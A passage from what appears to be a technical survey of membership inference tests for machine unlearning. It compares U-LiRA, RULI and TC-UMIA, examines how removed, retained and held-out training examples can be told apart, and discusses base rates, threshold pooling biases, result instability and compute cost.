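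RULI uses different targets from U-LiRA, which picks them at random, and it computes its likelihood ratio with kernel estimates and a different reference distribution. Comparing RULI on hard targets with U-LiRA on random ones therefore wouldn't show the effect of each change. An intermediate result for SCRUB on CIFAR-10 separates the two effects. The last column gives the smallest ε compatible with each rate, assuming δ = 0 and ignoring sampling error.

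| Test | Targets | True positive rate at 1% false positive rate | Smallest ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-LiRA | Random | 1.13% | 0.1 |
| U-LiRA | Strongly memorised | 8.6% | 2.2 |
| RULI | Strongly memorised | 11.8% | 2.5 |

Changing the targets adds about 7.5 percentage points and changing the test adds another 3.2, so the targets account for roughly 70% of the increase. The exact split depends on which change is made first, since the new test might add more or less than 3.2 points on random examples. But even with the old test, the better targets would have changed the result from almost no leakage to a clear warning.

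For l1-sparse unlearning, the original U-LiRA did slightly better than RULI on the same targets, so the new ratio is not always stronger. This may be because kernel estimates are weak in the tails. Naderloui and colleagues say that existing methods, including U-LiRA, underestimate privacy risks. Their results are much better evidence of a problem with how people choose examples than of a problem with U-LiRA's formula.

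The low figure for random targets is consistent with the high one for chosen targets. If about 1.7% of a random sample were as exposed as the chosen targets, and the test detected the rest at the chance rate of 1%, the overall detection rate would be 1.13%. This calculation is crude because it assumes the same threshold for both samples, but it shows how an average close to chance can hide a small group of poorly protected people.

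Other unlearning methods left more memorisation behind. After a method based on gradient ascent, RULI's true positive rate on CIFAR-10 was at least 20%, again at a 1% false positive rate. On WikiText-103, where the targets were sequences of seven consecutive words or word pieces, the rate reached 54%. With equal numbers of removed and held-out sequences, this would mean 54 correct detections for every false alarm. This was RULI's highest rate on these sequences, and the testers chose the targets, so it is a poor guide to how much memorisation remains of an average Wikipedia sentence.

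### Two conflicting figures for SCRUB

The version of U-LiRA in RULI's comparison is less accurate than the original, which affects how far the comparison can be relied on. On random examples from a single CIFAR-10 class, after unlearning with SCRUB, Naderloui and colleagues' version had an accuracy of 53.75%. The results of Hayes and colleagues, who also drew random examples from one class, imply an accuracy of roughly 58% to 65%.

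The difference between 53.75% and 62% accuracy is larger than it may look. For two Gaussians with equal spreads, the average scores are 0.19 standard deviations apart at 53.75% and 0.61 apart at 62%. The first result suggests that SCRUB had unlearned the examples almost completely, while the second suggests that a substantial shift in the scores remained.

The most likely explanation is how much the original models had memorised. Hayes and colleagues trained their models without mirrored or shifted copies of the images. The models reached only 73% accuracy on test images, and both tests were right more than 78% of the time before unlearning. A more accurate model trained on altered copies would have memorised less, so the tests' accuracy would be closer to chance after the same unlearning method. The tests' accuracy after unlearning therefore means little without their accuracy before it.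 A fall from 78% to 62% removes more than half of the advantage over chance, while a fall from 56% to 53.75% removes less than half, even though the second model looks safer afterwards.

Forget-set size is another candidate. Hayes and colleagues removed 200 images at a time, which was 0.8% of each model's training data. SCRUB uses accuracy on the whole forget set to decide when to stop. That accuracy moves in steps of five percentage points with 20 images but only half a point with 200, so the stopping point depends less on chance with the larger set. *Attribute-to-Delete* gives the forget sets of Hayes and colleagues as 20 images, a tenth of the size that they report. Its own run of the test used 50 base models instead of 256 and varied the size of the forget set, so its figures are not a direct repeat of the original.

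Using fewer shadow models could also lower the result, but probably not by enough. Hayes and colleagues had 128 scores of each kind for every image. If the best possible accuracy for an image is 62%, and the tester knows the spread of the scores and estimates only the two averages, the expected accuracy is about 62% with 128 scores of each kind, 60% with ten and 55% with two. Estimating the spreads as well would lower accuracy further for small samples, so a very small pool of shadow models might account for several percentage points, but a moderately smaller one would not.

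Another possible explanation is that the reference distributions differ. The printed algorithm uses retrained models, while the original image results seem to come from comparisons with models that had unlearned other images. If SCRUB slightly lowers the scores of all dog photographs, this could cancel the trace of a removed photograph in a comparison with retrained models, but not in the original comparison. If this happened often, the 53.75% would partly reflect a weaker test.

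The most plausible causes seem to be the overfitting of the original models and the choice of reference. If overfitting is the cause, both figures are correct for their own models, and SCRUB leaves less behind when there was less to remove. If the choice of reference is the cause, RULI's advantage over U-LiRA is partly an advantage over a weaker version of U-LiRA. Running both programs on one set of models, before and after unlearning, would distinguish between these explanations. Until someone does, the increase from 1.13% to 8.6% is safer to use than the difference between 8.6% and 11.8%, because the same program produced both figures in the first comparison.

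## Telling removed examples from retained ones

After unlearning, an example may be removed, retained or held out. Most people whose data helped train a model never ask for it to be removed, so retained examples are usually the largest group in the training data. The results so far compare removed examples with held-out ones and leave out the retained ones.

### Three distributions instead of two

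In an appendix, Hayes and colleagues extend U-LiRA to distinguish removed, retained and never-trained-on images. For each image, the tester collects scores from shadow models that unlearned it, kept it or never trained on it, and fits a Gaussian to each of the three sets. The tester then assigns the image to the group whose Gaussian is highest at the target model's score. Mistaking a removed image for a retained one counts as an error, even though both were in the training data.

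Retained images were easy to identify, and most errors confused removed images with held-out ones. Accuracy was no lower than in the two-way test. The appendix plots the scores of one CIFAR-10 image but gives no full table of errors. Before unlearning with SCRUB, the image's scores were the same whether or not it was due for removal, and they barely overlapped with its scores when held out. After unlearning, its scores when removed overlapped with those when held out, while its scores when retained stayed well apart.

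In the running example, the photograph scores about 5 under models that trained on it, before any unlearning. Suppose the developer unlearns other images and trains further on the retain set, so that the photograph's retained scores follow N(6, 1). Its removed scores still follow N(2.5, 1) and its held-out scores N(1, 1). The curves cross at 1.75 and 4.25, which gives these results:

| True group | Called held-out | Called removed | Called retained |
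|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out | 77.3% | 22.6% | 0.1% |
| Removed | 22.7% | 73.3% | 4.0% |
| Retained | 0.0% | 4.0% | 96.0% |

The three-way test misclassifies about 4% of retained examples, 27% of removed ones and 23% of held-out ones. Its overall accuracy is 82%, compared with 77% for the two-way test, but it is slightly worse at identifying removed examples. The average is higher only because retained examples are easy to classify, which may also partly explain the steady accuracy that Hayes and colleagues report.

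### Why separation from retained examples proves little

Unlearning should be judged by comparing the removed example's scores with those from models that never saw it. The clear gap between removed and retained examples doesn't show that unlearning worked, because it can be wide whether or not those scores match. The table shows the best accuracy for each pair of groups, with the retained scores still centred on 6 and the held-out scores on 1.

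| Average score of the removed photograph | Removed against retained | Removed against held-out |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (a trace remains) | 96.0% | 77% |
| 1 (matches retraining) | 99.4% | 50% |
| −0.5 (over-forgotten) | 99.9% | 77% |

A test can tell removed examples from retained ones almost perfectly in all three cases, and it does best when the method over-forgets. The two groups can also differ without any forgetting. If further training raises the retained examples' scores from 5 to 6 and leaves the removed examples' scores at 5, a test can tell the groups apart 69% of the time.

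Overall three-way accuracy is no better as a measure of success. The best possible accuracy is about 65% if unlearning does nothing, because removed and retained cases look the same, and about 66% if unlearning is perfect, because removed and held-out cases look the same. Complete failure and complete success are therefore indistinguishable from the overall figure alone, so testers need to publish the errors for each pair of groups.

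### Retained examples that become easier to detect

For people whose data is in the retain set, the more important comparison is how easily their own examples can be detected before and after unlearning. Hayes and colleagues measured the change in membership probability for CIFAR-10 dog images in the retain set. NegGrad+ made nearly 70% of them easier to detect as training data, and SCRUB and l1-sparse unlearning did the same for more than half.

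These shares include every increase, however small. Random variation alone would raise the probability for about half the images, so "more than half" is weak evidence of harm unless we also know how large the changes were. The figure for NegGrad+ is harder to explain by random variation.

Hayes and colleagues suggest overfitting as the cause, because many unlearning methods train further on the retain set. This would matter most for images that were previously hard to detect. For the sharp, ordinary photograph that averaged 3 without training and 3.2 with it, the best possible test is right 54% of the time. If further training raises the retained score to 4.2 and leaves the held-out score at 3, the test's accuracy rises to 73%. For the running example's photograph, the same one-point increase raises the best accuracy only from 98% to 99%. If further training raised the held-out scores just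 as much, neither photograph would become easier to detect.

Some of the added exposure could come from the removal itself. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) found in *The Privacy Onion Effect* that removing the training examples most vulnerable to a privacy attack exposes others that had been safe. This could happen when a dataset contains two similar photographs of an unusual dog. While both are present, neither affects the model much on its own. Once one is removed, the model has to learn the unusual features from the other, which makes the remaining photograph easier to detect.

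Full retraining would not prevent this exposure, so a developer cannot avoid it just by choosing a better unlearning method. Comparing the unlearned model with a retrained one would show how much leakage the method added. Hayes and colleagues instead compared the unlearned model with the model before unlearning, so their result combines the leakage added by the method with the leakage that retraining would also cause.

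Whichever the cause, if a hospital trains a model on patient records, erasure requests from some patients could make it easier for an outsider to learn that another patient in the training data was treated there. That patient has no say in those requests and would probably never hear of them.

### Retained examples that the model gets wrong

Unlearning can also damage what a model has learned from retained examples, as Naderloui and colleagues found with strongly memorised images. They chose images that ordinary LiRA, run with 256 shadow models, could detect at a false positive rate of 0.01%. These made up 627 of 25,000 CIFAR-10 images (about 2.5%) and about 10% of the CIFAR-100 images. The researchers removed some of them and kept others in the retain set. The table shows percentage accuracy on retained images after unlearning.

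| Method | All retained, CIFAR-10 | Strongly memorised, CIFAR-10 | Strongly memorised, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 99.8 | 96.2 | 99.0 |
| NegGrad+ | 96.9 | 81.0 | 87.0 |
| SCRUB | 97.6 | 70.1 | 83.7 |
| Gradient ascent, then fine-tuning | 94.4 | 62.5 | 100.0 |
| l1-sparse | 94.8 | 45.1 | 50.5 |

On CIFAR-10, the four inexact methods averaged about 65% accuracy on the strongly memorised images, against 96% for retraining. Accuracy over the whole retain set never falls below 94%, so it shows almost none of this drop. Most of the percentages are consistent with counts out of roughly 100 images, so each could be off by several points, but the gap from retraining is much larger. On CIFAR-100, gradient ascent followed by fine-tuning left no errors on the strongly memorised images, so the damage isn't inevitable.

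A person in one of these photographs may gain some privacy if the model memorises the photograph less, but the model will then work less well for unusual cases. If Feldman is right that memorising rare examples helps a model with similar new ones, the loss could extend to people who were never in the training data. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images was also lower after inexact unlearning (between 84% and 90%) than after retraining (90.7%), though these averages don't show whether accuracy fell most on unusual images.

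The finding that retained images become easier to detect is consistent with this loss of accuracy. If 70% of retained images become easier to detect, the strongly memorised ones, which make up only about 2.5% of CIFAR-10, could all be among the other 30%. Further training can make a model more confident about ordinary images while the steps that raise the error on the forget set disrupt what it learned about rare ones.

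A single image can also be both misclassified and detectable. Suppose an unusual photograph scores −2 in models that never saw it and 3 in models trained on it, and unlearning other images lowers the second score to −0.5. The model now gives the right label a probability of only 0.38 and may well choose another. But −0.5 is still well above −2, so a per-example test could detect the photograph 77% of the time, down from 99% before unlearning.

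But nobody has shown both effects in the same models. Hayes and colleagues tested heavily overfitted networks, while the retrained networks in the RULI experiment reached about 90% test accuracy.

### Comparing the model before and after unlearning

U-LiRA queries only the unlearned model, but some observers will also have used the earlier version. Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, designed a three-way test called TC-UMIA for an observer who can query both. It is a population test with four steps:

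1. Train a shadow model and unlearn a random 2% of its training data.
2. Take equal numbers of removed, retained and held-out examples, and record the probability that the model gives each one's correct label before and after unlearning.
3. Train a small neural network to sort these pairs of probabilities into the three groups.
4. Query both versions of the target model on an example, and give the resulting pair to the network.

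The observer needs output probabilities and a dataset for training the shadow models, but does not need to know the target's architecture or unlearning method. The overall score fell by at most about 4 percentage points when Fu and colleagues used the wrong architecture for the shadow models, and by at most about 8 when they used the wrong unlearning method.

They tested two exact and three inexact unlearning methods on image classifiers and a small language model. The table gives F1 scores for ResNet-18, in per cent. An F1 score combines the share of a group that the test finds with the share of its guesses for that group that are correct. The overall score equals accuracy here, so random guessing would give about 33.

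| Dataset and method | Overall | Held-out | Removed | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CINIC-10, retraining | 59.3 | 57.8 | 55.3 | 63.8 |
| CINIC-10, SCRUB | 57.0 | 60.8 | 49.3 | 59.5 |
| CIFAR-100, retraining | 80.0 | 79.1 | 79.7 | 80.8 |
| CIFAR-100, SCRUB | 73.6 | 83.5 | 70.7 | 68.5 |
| TinyImageNet, retraining | 92.5 | 93.6 | 91.2 | 92.7 |
| TinyImageNet, SCRUB | 89.3 | 93.7 | 85.9 | 88.6 |

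The test identifies removed images even after retraining, when the new model contains no information about them, because it also uses the old model, which was trained on them. No unlearning method can change the old model's scores, which in the running example are enough to separate a removed photograph (about 5) from a held-out one (about 1) with 98% accuracy.

A high score for removed images in this test is therefore not evidence of residual memorisation. It can even indicate good unlearning, because removed images stand out more from retained ones as a method lowers the model's confidence in them. This would explain why removed images were easier to recognise after retraining than after SCRUB on all three datasets.

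In Fu and colleagues' results for ResNet-18, the test scored higher on retained images than on both removed and held-out ones in only 4 of the 15 combinations of dataset and method. These results don't support their statement that the test usually does best on retained images. At a 5% false positive rate, the test found 44% of retained CIFAR-100 images after retraining, compared with 69% of removed ones and 75% of held-out ones.

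This does not necessarily contradict the finding by Hayes and colleagues that retained images are easy to identify, because the tests differ. Both versions of the model may give a probability of 0.99 to an easy held-out image and to a retained one. A population test cannot tell the two images apart, but a three-way U-LiRA may be able to, because it has reference scores for each image.

### How much the retained examples leak

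To measure the change for retained people, Fu and colleagues ran an older population test, ML-Leaks, on the models before and after unlearning. They recorded the share of retained images that each test called training data, in per cent. The results after retraining were:

| Dataset | ML-Leaks, old model | ML-Leaks, new model | TC-UMIA, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80.3 | 92.9 | 96.1 |
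| CIFAR-100 | 82.0 | 92.7 | 95.7 |
| TinyImageNet | 72.3 | 86.4 | 94.6 |

The paper's introduction gives figures for the new model that are 2 or 3 points lower, apparently for the same experiment. The direction of the result is the same in both sets of figures, and also for SISA (the exact scheme that splits the training data) and the three inexact methods.

These shares are true positive rates given without false positive rates, so they overstate what an observer learns. A test that called every image retained would score 100%. For CIFAR-100 after retraining, TC-UMIA found 95.7% of retained images but had an F1 score of only 80.8%. If both figures describe the same runs, only about 70% of the images it called retained were in fact retained, and it wrongly called about a fifth of the other images retained. The rise for ML-Leaks could also partly reflect a greater tendency to call any image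 training data.

The increase in the retained examples' exposure is also surprisingly large, given that only about 2% of the data was removed before retraining. Fu and colleagues attribute this to training fitting the retained examples more closely without the forget set. In their supporting measurements, the gap in accuracy between retained and held-out images grew only from 24.2 to 26.4 percentage points. The gap between retained and removed images grew from 1.1 to 23.4 points, but successful unlearning should produce that change, and it does not by itself expose anyone in the retain set. Retraining once more on all the data and repeating the test would show how much of the increase in exposure comes from removal rather than from differences between training runs.

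The models were also badly overfitted. After retraining, the CIFAR-100 model classified 98% of retained images correctly but only 31% of test images. For TinyImageNet, the figures were almost 100% and 13%. Naderloui and colleagues, some of whom also worked on this study, had rejected ResNets trained from scratch on TinyImageNet because they overfitted. When Fu and colleagues used CIFAR-10 models with little overfitting before and after unlearning, TC-UMIA's overall score fell to 37.5%, not far above guessing. People whose data is in the retain set of a well-trained model may therefore face much less risk than they would if the headline figures applied to it.

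### When the person requesting removal is the attacker

Someone who asks for erasure has good reason to query a model before and after, to check that the developer complied. In *Dual-View Inference Attack*, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out that they could also use the same answers to investigate other people's data. The paper's test uses only the change in the probability of the correct label. Xue, Hu and colleagues argue that a model's predictions on retained images stay fairly stable because it has memorised them, while its predictions on held-out images shift more when part of its training data is removed. The test computes a likelihood ratio as LiRA does, but with one pair of Gaussians for all images.

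Xue and colleagues also state a theorem that access to both models reveals extra information exactly when the distribution of changes differs between retained and held-out examples. This is too strong as stated. If unlearning multiplied every probability by 0.9, retained images, which start with higher probabilities, would change more than held-out ones, but the new probabilities could be calculated from the old ones and would reveal nothing extra. The second model helps only if its outputs provide information about membership that the first model's outputs do not.

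Fu and colleagues found that the change alone separates retained from held-out images poorly, because both often change very little. This conflicts with the premise of Xue and colleagues' test. The size of the forget set may explain some of the disagreement, since Xue and colleagues removed 5% of the data in their illustrative experiment and larger removals cause larger changes.

The same weakness affects TC-ULiRA, a three-way extension of U-LiRA that Fu and colleagues propose without reporting results. It fits three Gaussians to the change in confidence score between the two models. With exact retraining, a retained photograph might score 5 both times and a held-out one 1 both times. The change would be zero for each, so the test would discard the difference between 5 and 1 that separates them. As printed, the algorithm also draws random examples in each round instead of following the target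 example, which makes it closer to a population test. A per-example version would need to fit the pair of scores for the same image across many shadow models.

### Protecting people who stay in the data

Withdrawing the old model would stop new queries but would not erase answers that someone had already saved. Fu and colleagues instead tested defences that reduce what each model reveals. They used a small image network trained on CIFAR-10, with retraining as the unlearning method. All figures are percentages.

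| Defence | TC-UMIA overall score | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 68.0 |
| Return only the predicted label | 53.3 | 68.0 |
| Dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training) | 43.9 | 63.2 |
| Differentially private training, ε = 5 | 34.6 | 49.8 |

Differentially private training, which limits each example's effect on the weights and adds noise to it, brought the test's performance close to random guessing but lowered the model's accuracy by 18 percentage points. Dropout provided much of the same protection and lowered accuracy by less than 5 points.

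Hayes and colleagues suggest applying differential privacy only when the developer fine-tunes on the retain set during unlearning. This would limit new leakage from that step, but it could not remove what the original model had already memorised about the people whose data was retained.

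## How far the numbers can be trusted

A U-LiRA result depends on which models the tester happened to train, how much those models overfit and how the tester combined the scores. Most studies of these problems used LiRA on models that had not gone through unlearning, so their findings apply to U-LiRA only where the two tests share the step that causes the problem.

### The same image in different runs

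The best evidence about U-LiRA's reliability comes from a CIFAR-10 image that Hayes and colleagues followed through 100 unlearned models. The models differed only in the order of their training batches, yet the test failed to detect the image in ten of them. In about ten more, it detected the image with little confidence, giving a membership probability between 0.5 and 0.6. The test made similar mistakes on another 100 models that had never trained on the image. Many of the 5,000 dog images had probabilities that varied widely from one model to the next.

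U-LiRA's accuracy on an image describes how often the unlearning procedure leaves a detectable trace, which is a problem for a developer who will release only one model produced by that procedure. A photograph that usually stays detectable may not be detectable in that model. Estimates from small trials are also imprecise. If the test is right on 8 of 10 target models, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 44% to 97%, which includes chance.

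A related weakness is that the shadow models often share a base model. The researchers ran unlearning 40 times on each of the 256 base models, and an image in a model's training data appeared in about three of the 40 forget sets. The 128 scores for a removed image therefore come from perhaps 55 to 80 separately trained networks, depending on how the researchers divided the models between shadows and targets. Two scores from the same base model tend to be alike because the network had the same starting weights and training data.

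Suppose every base model supplied two of the 128 scores, and differences between base models accounted for 80% of the variance. The 128 scores would then estimate the average only as precisely as 71 independent ones. That would hardly change the test's accuracy, which starts to fall only with much smaller samples. But a tester who treated the 128 scores as independent would calculate too narrow a margin of error. The same applies to the 5,120 target models, which also come from no more than 256 base models.

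### Overfitted and well-trained models

Jebreel and colleagues studied how much LiRA's success depends on overfitting, but did not test unlearning. They first repeated the training set-up of the original LiRA experiments on CIFAR-10. Then they added standard measures against overfitting: more varied alterations of the training images, dropout, and a doubled penalty on large weights. Finally, they used transfer learning, fine-tuning an ImageNet-trained network on CIFAR-10 for five passes.

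| Training | Test accuracy | Test loss divided by training loss | LiRA's true positive rate at 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | 93.6% | 71 | 10.3% |
| Better regularised | 94.1% | 1.9 | 2.7% |
| Regularised, with transfer learning | 97.0% | 1.4 | 0.5% |

The privacy gain came with no loss of accuracy. The gap between training and test accuracy was a poor guide to the risk. It shrank only from 6.3 to 4.7 percentage points between the first two rows, while LiRA's detection rate fell by nearly three-quarters. The ratio of losses tracked the risk much better. Across 41 training set-ups, models with higher ratios were consistently easier to attack. A developer can also calculate the ratio without training any shadow models.

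The last row adds transfer learning but also switches the network from ResNet-18 to the newer EfficientNet-V2, so transfer learning may not explain all of the improvement. The experiment also tested only how well an outsider could detect the CIFAR-10 images, not the ImageNet images that the network was trained on first.

Part of the fall also comes from the test rather than the models. LiRA normally estimates the spread of scores separately for each image, but Jebreel and colleagues also ran a version that uses one spread for all images. It did slightly worse on the overfitted models but better on the others. Taking the better version for each set of models, the true positive rate still falls sharply, from 10.3% to 3.5% to 0.8%. U-LiRA also estimates separate spreads, so a shared spread might strengthen it when unlearning has brought the two distributions close together, but it would be worse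 at detecting images where unlearning mainly changed the spread.

Hayes and colleagues ran U-LiRA on heavily overfitted CIFAR-10 models, so the figures would probably be lower on better models. Differences in overfitting may also explain why published figures for SCRUB disagree. But good training cannot guarantee a good result after unlearning, because over-forgetting and extra fine-tuning can both leave new traces. Running U-LiRA on all three kinds of model, before and after unlearning, would show whether overfitting or these new traces have the larger effect.

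### Base rates and thresholds

Membership tests are usually scored on equal numbers of members and non-members. Real candidates seldom come in equal numbers, and the difference matters a great deal to anyone drawing a conclusion about one person. Precision is the share of flagged candidates that the test flagged correctly:

precision = (π × true positive rate) / (π × true positive rate + (1 − π) × false positive rate)

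where π is the share of candidates that really are removed examples. In the running example, U-LiRA detects 20% of removed cases at a 1% false positive rate and 5.6% at a 0.1% rate. If every candidate is about as hard as that photograph, precision is as follows:

| Share of candidates that are removed examples | Precision at a 1% false positive rate | Precision at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
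| 50% | 95% | 98% |
| 10% | 69% | 86% |
| 1% | 17% | 36% |

Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidates are removed examples and the other 990 were never in the training data. The test flags about two of the 10 and about ten of the 990, so about two in 12 flagged candidates, or 17%, are removed examples.

An outsider also has to choose a threshold without seeing how the target model scores its own training data. Jebreel and colleagues measured how much this weakens LiRA when aiming for a false positive rate of 0.001%. Each CIFAR-10 model had 25,000 held-out images, and 0.001% of 25,000 is a quarter of an image. A threshold set on the target model itself could therefore allow no false positives, so its precision was 100% by construction.

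Thresholds taken from shadow models did worse. For the better-regularised models, the false positive rate averaged 0.033%, or 33 times the intended rate. Precision averaged 91% when a tenth of the candidates were members and 67% when a hundredth were. With transfer learning, these figures dropped to 71% and 49%. Even these precision averages overstate the test's reliability, because a few target models seem to have produced most of the false alarms. Calculating precision from the regularised models' average true and false positive rates, with a tenth of the candidates as members, gives only 43%.

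A developer or auditor who checks unlearning does not face these problems, because they know which examples were in the forget set. They can measure the false positive rate instead of guessing it. The base rate doesn't matter to them either, because they want to know whether unlearned models differ from models that never saw the example. They can judge that from the true and false positive rates, whatever the mix of candidates. Jebreel and colleagues accept that base rates don't change the trade-off between the two rates.

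This reply seems right for an audit, but it limits what an audit result means. An accuracy of 77% is good evidence that the unlearning method failed, but it does not mean that a stranger could pick out the people who asked for erasure with 77% confidence. An auditor can also still get a misleadingly high accuracy by choosing the best of many thresholds on the same cases that they report. To avoid this, the auditor can choose the threshold on one group of target models and report results on another, or use U-LiRA's default rule, which flags any membership probability above one half and needs no tuning.

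### Which images the test flags

A developer might want a list of the people for whom unlearning failed. Jebreel and colleagues tested how stable such a list would be for LiRA. They repeated the whole CIFAR-10 procedure 12 times with 256 models each time, changing only the random seeds. For each run, they listed every image that the test flagged in at least one of the 128 models trained on it. They also ranked the images by how much higher each one's typical likelihood ratio was in models trained on it than in models that were not.

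| Rule | Images on a typical list | Shared by two runs, on average | On all 12 lists | On at least one list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at a 0.001% false positive rate | about 1,550 | 954 | 367 | 4,833 |
| Threshold at a 0.1% false positive rate | about 6,350 | 4,239 | 2,748 | 18,132 |
| Top 1% of the ranking | 500 | 330 | 134 | 1,153 |
| Top 2.24% of the ranking | 1,121 | 816 | 368 | 2,280 |
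| Top 10% of the ranking | 5,000 | 4,157 | 2,633 | 7,851 |

Jebreel and colleagues summarise the first row by dividing 367 by 4,833, which gives 7.6%. Combining runs from four different training set-ups gave 2.5%. These percentages make the lists look less stable than they are, because every extra run adds names to the denominator and can only remove them from the numerator. About 24% of a typical list in the first row appeared on all 12 lists, which is still poor if the list is supposed to name particular people.

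Selecting images by rank worked better than using a threshold. The top 2.24% contained almost the same number of stable images as the strictest threshold, but fewer than half as many images entered or left the set between runs. The ranking of all 50,000 images was also fairly steady, with an average correlation of 0.83 between runs. About 70% of the images that dropped out of the top 1% stayed in the top 3%.

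Requiring stricter evidence within a single run did not make the detections much more consistent across runs. Jebreel and colleagues looked for images that LiRA detected in at least 64 of the 128 models trained on them, with no false alarms in the 128 models that were not. Across 12 runs, 401 images met this standard at least once, but none met it in every run. A single false alarm excludes an image, which probably explains some of the variation between runs.

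These experiments did not include unlearning, which adds more randomness, so lists from U-LiRA could well be less stable. The same instability affects tests that use chosen targets. Naderloui and colleagues used LiRA to pick their strongly memorised images, and a second run would probably have picked a partly different group. Their average results should still hold, but claims about a particular image are less reliable. A developer who wants to know who is at risk would do better to rank everyone and treat the top 10% as exposed than to trust a short list from one run.

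### Training sets drawn from one pool

Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, identify two biases in how researchers usually calculate LiRA's results. The first arises because researchers draw every shadow model's training set from one fixed collection, often using half of it each time, although in theory each model trains on a fresh sample from the whole population. The training sets therefore overlap heavily and produce similar models, whose scores vary less than they would with fresh data. This makes a given shift easier to detect.

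A standard result in survey sampling gives the size of the effect. If each training set contains N of the N₊ examples in the pool, the variance shrinks by a factor of about

f = 1 − N / N₊

For two Gaussians, the area under the curve (AUC) of a simple threshold test is

AUC = Φ( (μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ_in² + σ_out²) )

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard Gaussian that lies below x. In the running example, the means are 1.5 apart and both variances are 1, so the AUC is Φ(1.06), or 0.86. If every model uses half the pool, f is 0.5, both variances fall to 0.5, and the AUC rises to Φ(1.5), or 0.93. The best accuracy rises from 77% to 86%. The true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate doubles, from 20% to 42%.

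This is an upper estimate, because some of the variation comes from the starting weights and the batch order, and a fixed pool does not reduce that part. If half the variance in the running example came from those sources, the AUC would be 0.89. Jälkö and colleagues therefore offer two corrections. The simple one divides the observed variance by f. The other first trains models on different fractions of the pool to estimate how much of the variance depends on the data.

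They tested both corrections on LiRA, using medical images and a table of personal records. As they shrank the pool while keeping the training set the same size, the uncorrected AUC increasingly exceeded a reference figure from a much larger population. Both corrections reduced this error. On the table of records, the simple one overcorrected when models used a large fraction of the pool, while the second generally stayed closer to the reference figure.

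The CIFAR-10 experiments with U-LiRA also drew training sets from half of a fixed pool, so they may have the same bias. The PaLM 2 experiment is an extreme case, because none of the variation within each group of models came from the data. The argument does not depend on whether the models later went through unlearning, but Jälkö and colleagues did not test unlearned models, and unlearning may add variation that the simple correction would wrongly inflate.

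The target models come from the same pool as the shadow models, so a tester who knows that pool does achieve the higher figure. It is too high only as an estimate for someone who knows the general population but not the collection the developer drew from. The effect cannot make the test show leakage where there is none, because if unlearned and held-out scores have the same distribution, shrinking both variances equally leaves the AUC at 0.5. This bias therefore does not undermine a near-chance result, but an intermediate one may overstate the leak.

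### One threshold for many examples

The second bias comes from pooling. Most testers cannot train enough models to measure one image's true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, so they pool the likelihood ratios of many images and set one threshold for all of them. Jälkö and colleagues show that the pooled rates are the averages of the individual images' rates. A pooled false positive rate of 1% may therefore combine images with very different rates.

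The table compares using one threshold for two photographs with using a separate threshold for each. The first is the photograph from the running example, whose removed and held-out scores have centres 1.5 standard deviations apart. The second is one whose influence unlearning has almost eliminated, so the gap is only 0.3 standard deviations.

| | Running-example photograph | Almost unlearned photograph | Average |
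|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, false positive rate | 2% | 0% | 1% |
| One threshold, true positive rate | 29% | 0% | 14.5% |
| Separate thresholds, false positive rate | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Separate thresholds, true positive rate | 20% | 2% | 11% |

With the single threshold, all the false alarms fall on the first photograph, where allowing them yields the most detections. This maximises the number of correct detections, but it gives the wrong figure for how exposed the average person is when the false-alarm rate is 1% for each person.

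The remedy requires no extra training. For each image, the tester subtracts the mean of the held-out scores, divides by their standard deviation, and flips the sign if the "in" scores are lower. Every image's held-out scores then follow the same standard Gaussian, so one threshold gives all images the same false positive rate. Jälkö and colleagues compared the results with a direct average over individual images, based on 4,096 models. Ordinary pooling overstated LiRA's true positive rate, but the corrected figure was close to the direct average even with 64 shadow models.

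The sign flip makes this correction a good fit for U-LiRA, because unlearning raises some images' scores above the reference and lowers others below it. But once the tester has rescaled the scores, the test checks for a shift in one direction, so it is poor at detecting cases where unlearning changed only the spread of an image's scores.

Neither kind of average shows who is worst off. Jälkö and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Aerni and colleagues in which LiRA's average true positive rate was 4% at a 0.1% false positive rate, while for some examples it reached 99.9%. Measuring such extremes directly takes many models, because a false positive rate of 0.1% for a single image means one error in 1,000 held-out models. Fitting Gaussians and reporting the AUC for each image would take fewer models and reveal the people whose scores are widely separated, though it could miss a leak that appears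 only in rare cases.

### What the test costs

Even with small networks and a small dataset, CIFAR-10, Jebreel and colleagues needed about 29 hours to train 256 shadow models, compared with seven minutes for one model. U-LiRA needs the same shadow models plus thousands of unlearning runs. A tester can reuse the shadow models for every unlearning method, but has to repeat the unlearning runs for each method and each change to its settings.

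The number of runs depends heavily on the test's design. Grimes, Abidi and colleagues point out in *Gone but Not Forgotten* that the test Kurmanji and colleagues used on SCRUB took over 2.5 million unlearning runs for each method. Hayes and colleagues used 10,240. At seven seconds per run, about what GSUO took in its own experiment, 10,240 runs take 20 hours and 2.5 million take more than six months. Testers can split the runs between machines, but few will do so for every learning rate they try.

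Grimes and colleagues suggest going back to the offline form of LiRA, which does not model the "in" scores. Their version needs only one unlearning run, so it is practical for checking a model that goes through unlearning repeatedly. They expect it to be weaker than the full test but much stronger than a population test. Like the offline form, it does not detect over-forgetting.

### Fixing the forget set

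*Attribute-to-Delete* used Efficient-ULIRA, an implementation of U-LiRA that needs less compute. The paper outlines the test with a single fixed forget set. The tester holds back some validation examples, trains models on different samples of the remaining data, unlearns the forget set from each model, and compares the scores of the unlearned and validation examples.

Fixing the forget set greatly reduces the number of unlearning runs needed. If every base model is trained on the whole set, one unlearning run per base model yields a new score for every removed example, so 128 runs give 128 scores per example. Those scores also come from 128 separately trained networks, which solves the problem of shared base models. However, the results apply only to that forget set. That may be what a developer with a particular batch of erasure requests wants, but the results don't show how well the next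 batch would be unlearned, and it might be harder.

*Attribute-to-Delete* points out that an unlearning method would pass the comparison with validation examples if it damaged the model so badly that the model guessed at random. The model would then treat removed and validation examples alike. Any result from this comparison therefore needs to be reported with the model's accuracy.

### Two shadow models instead of hundreds

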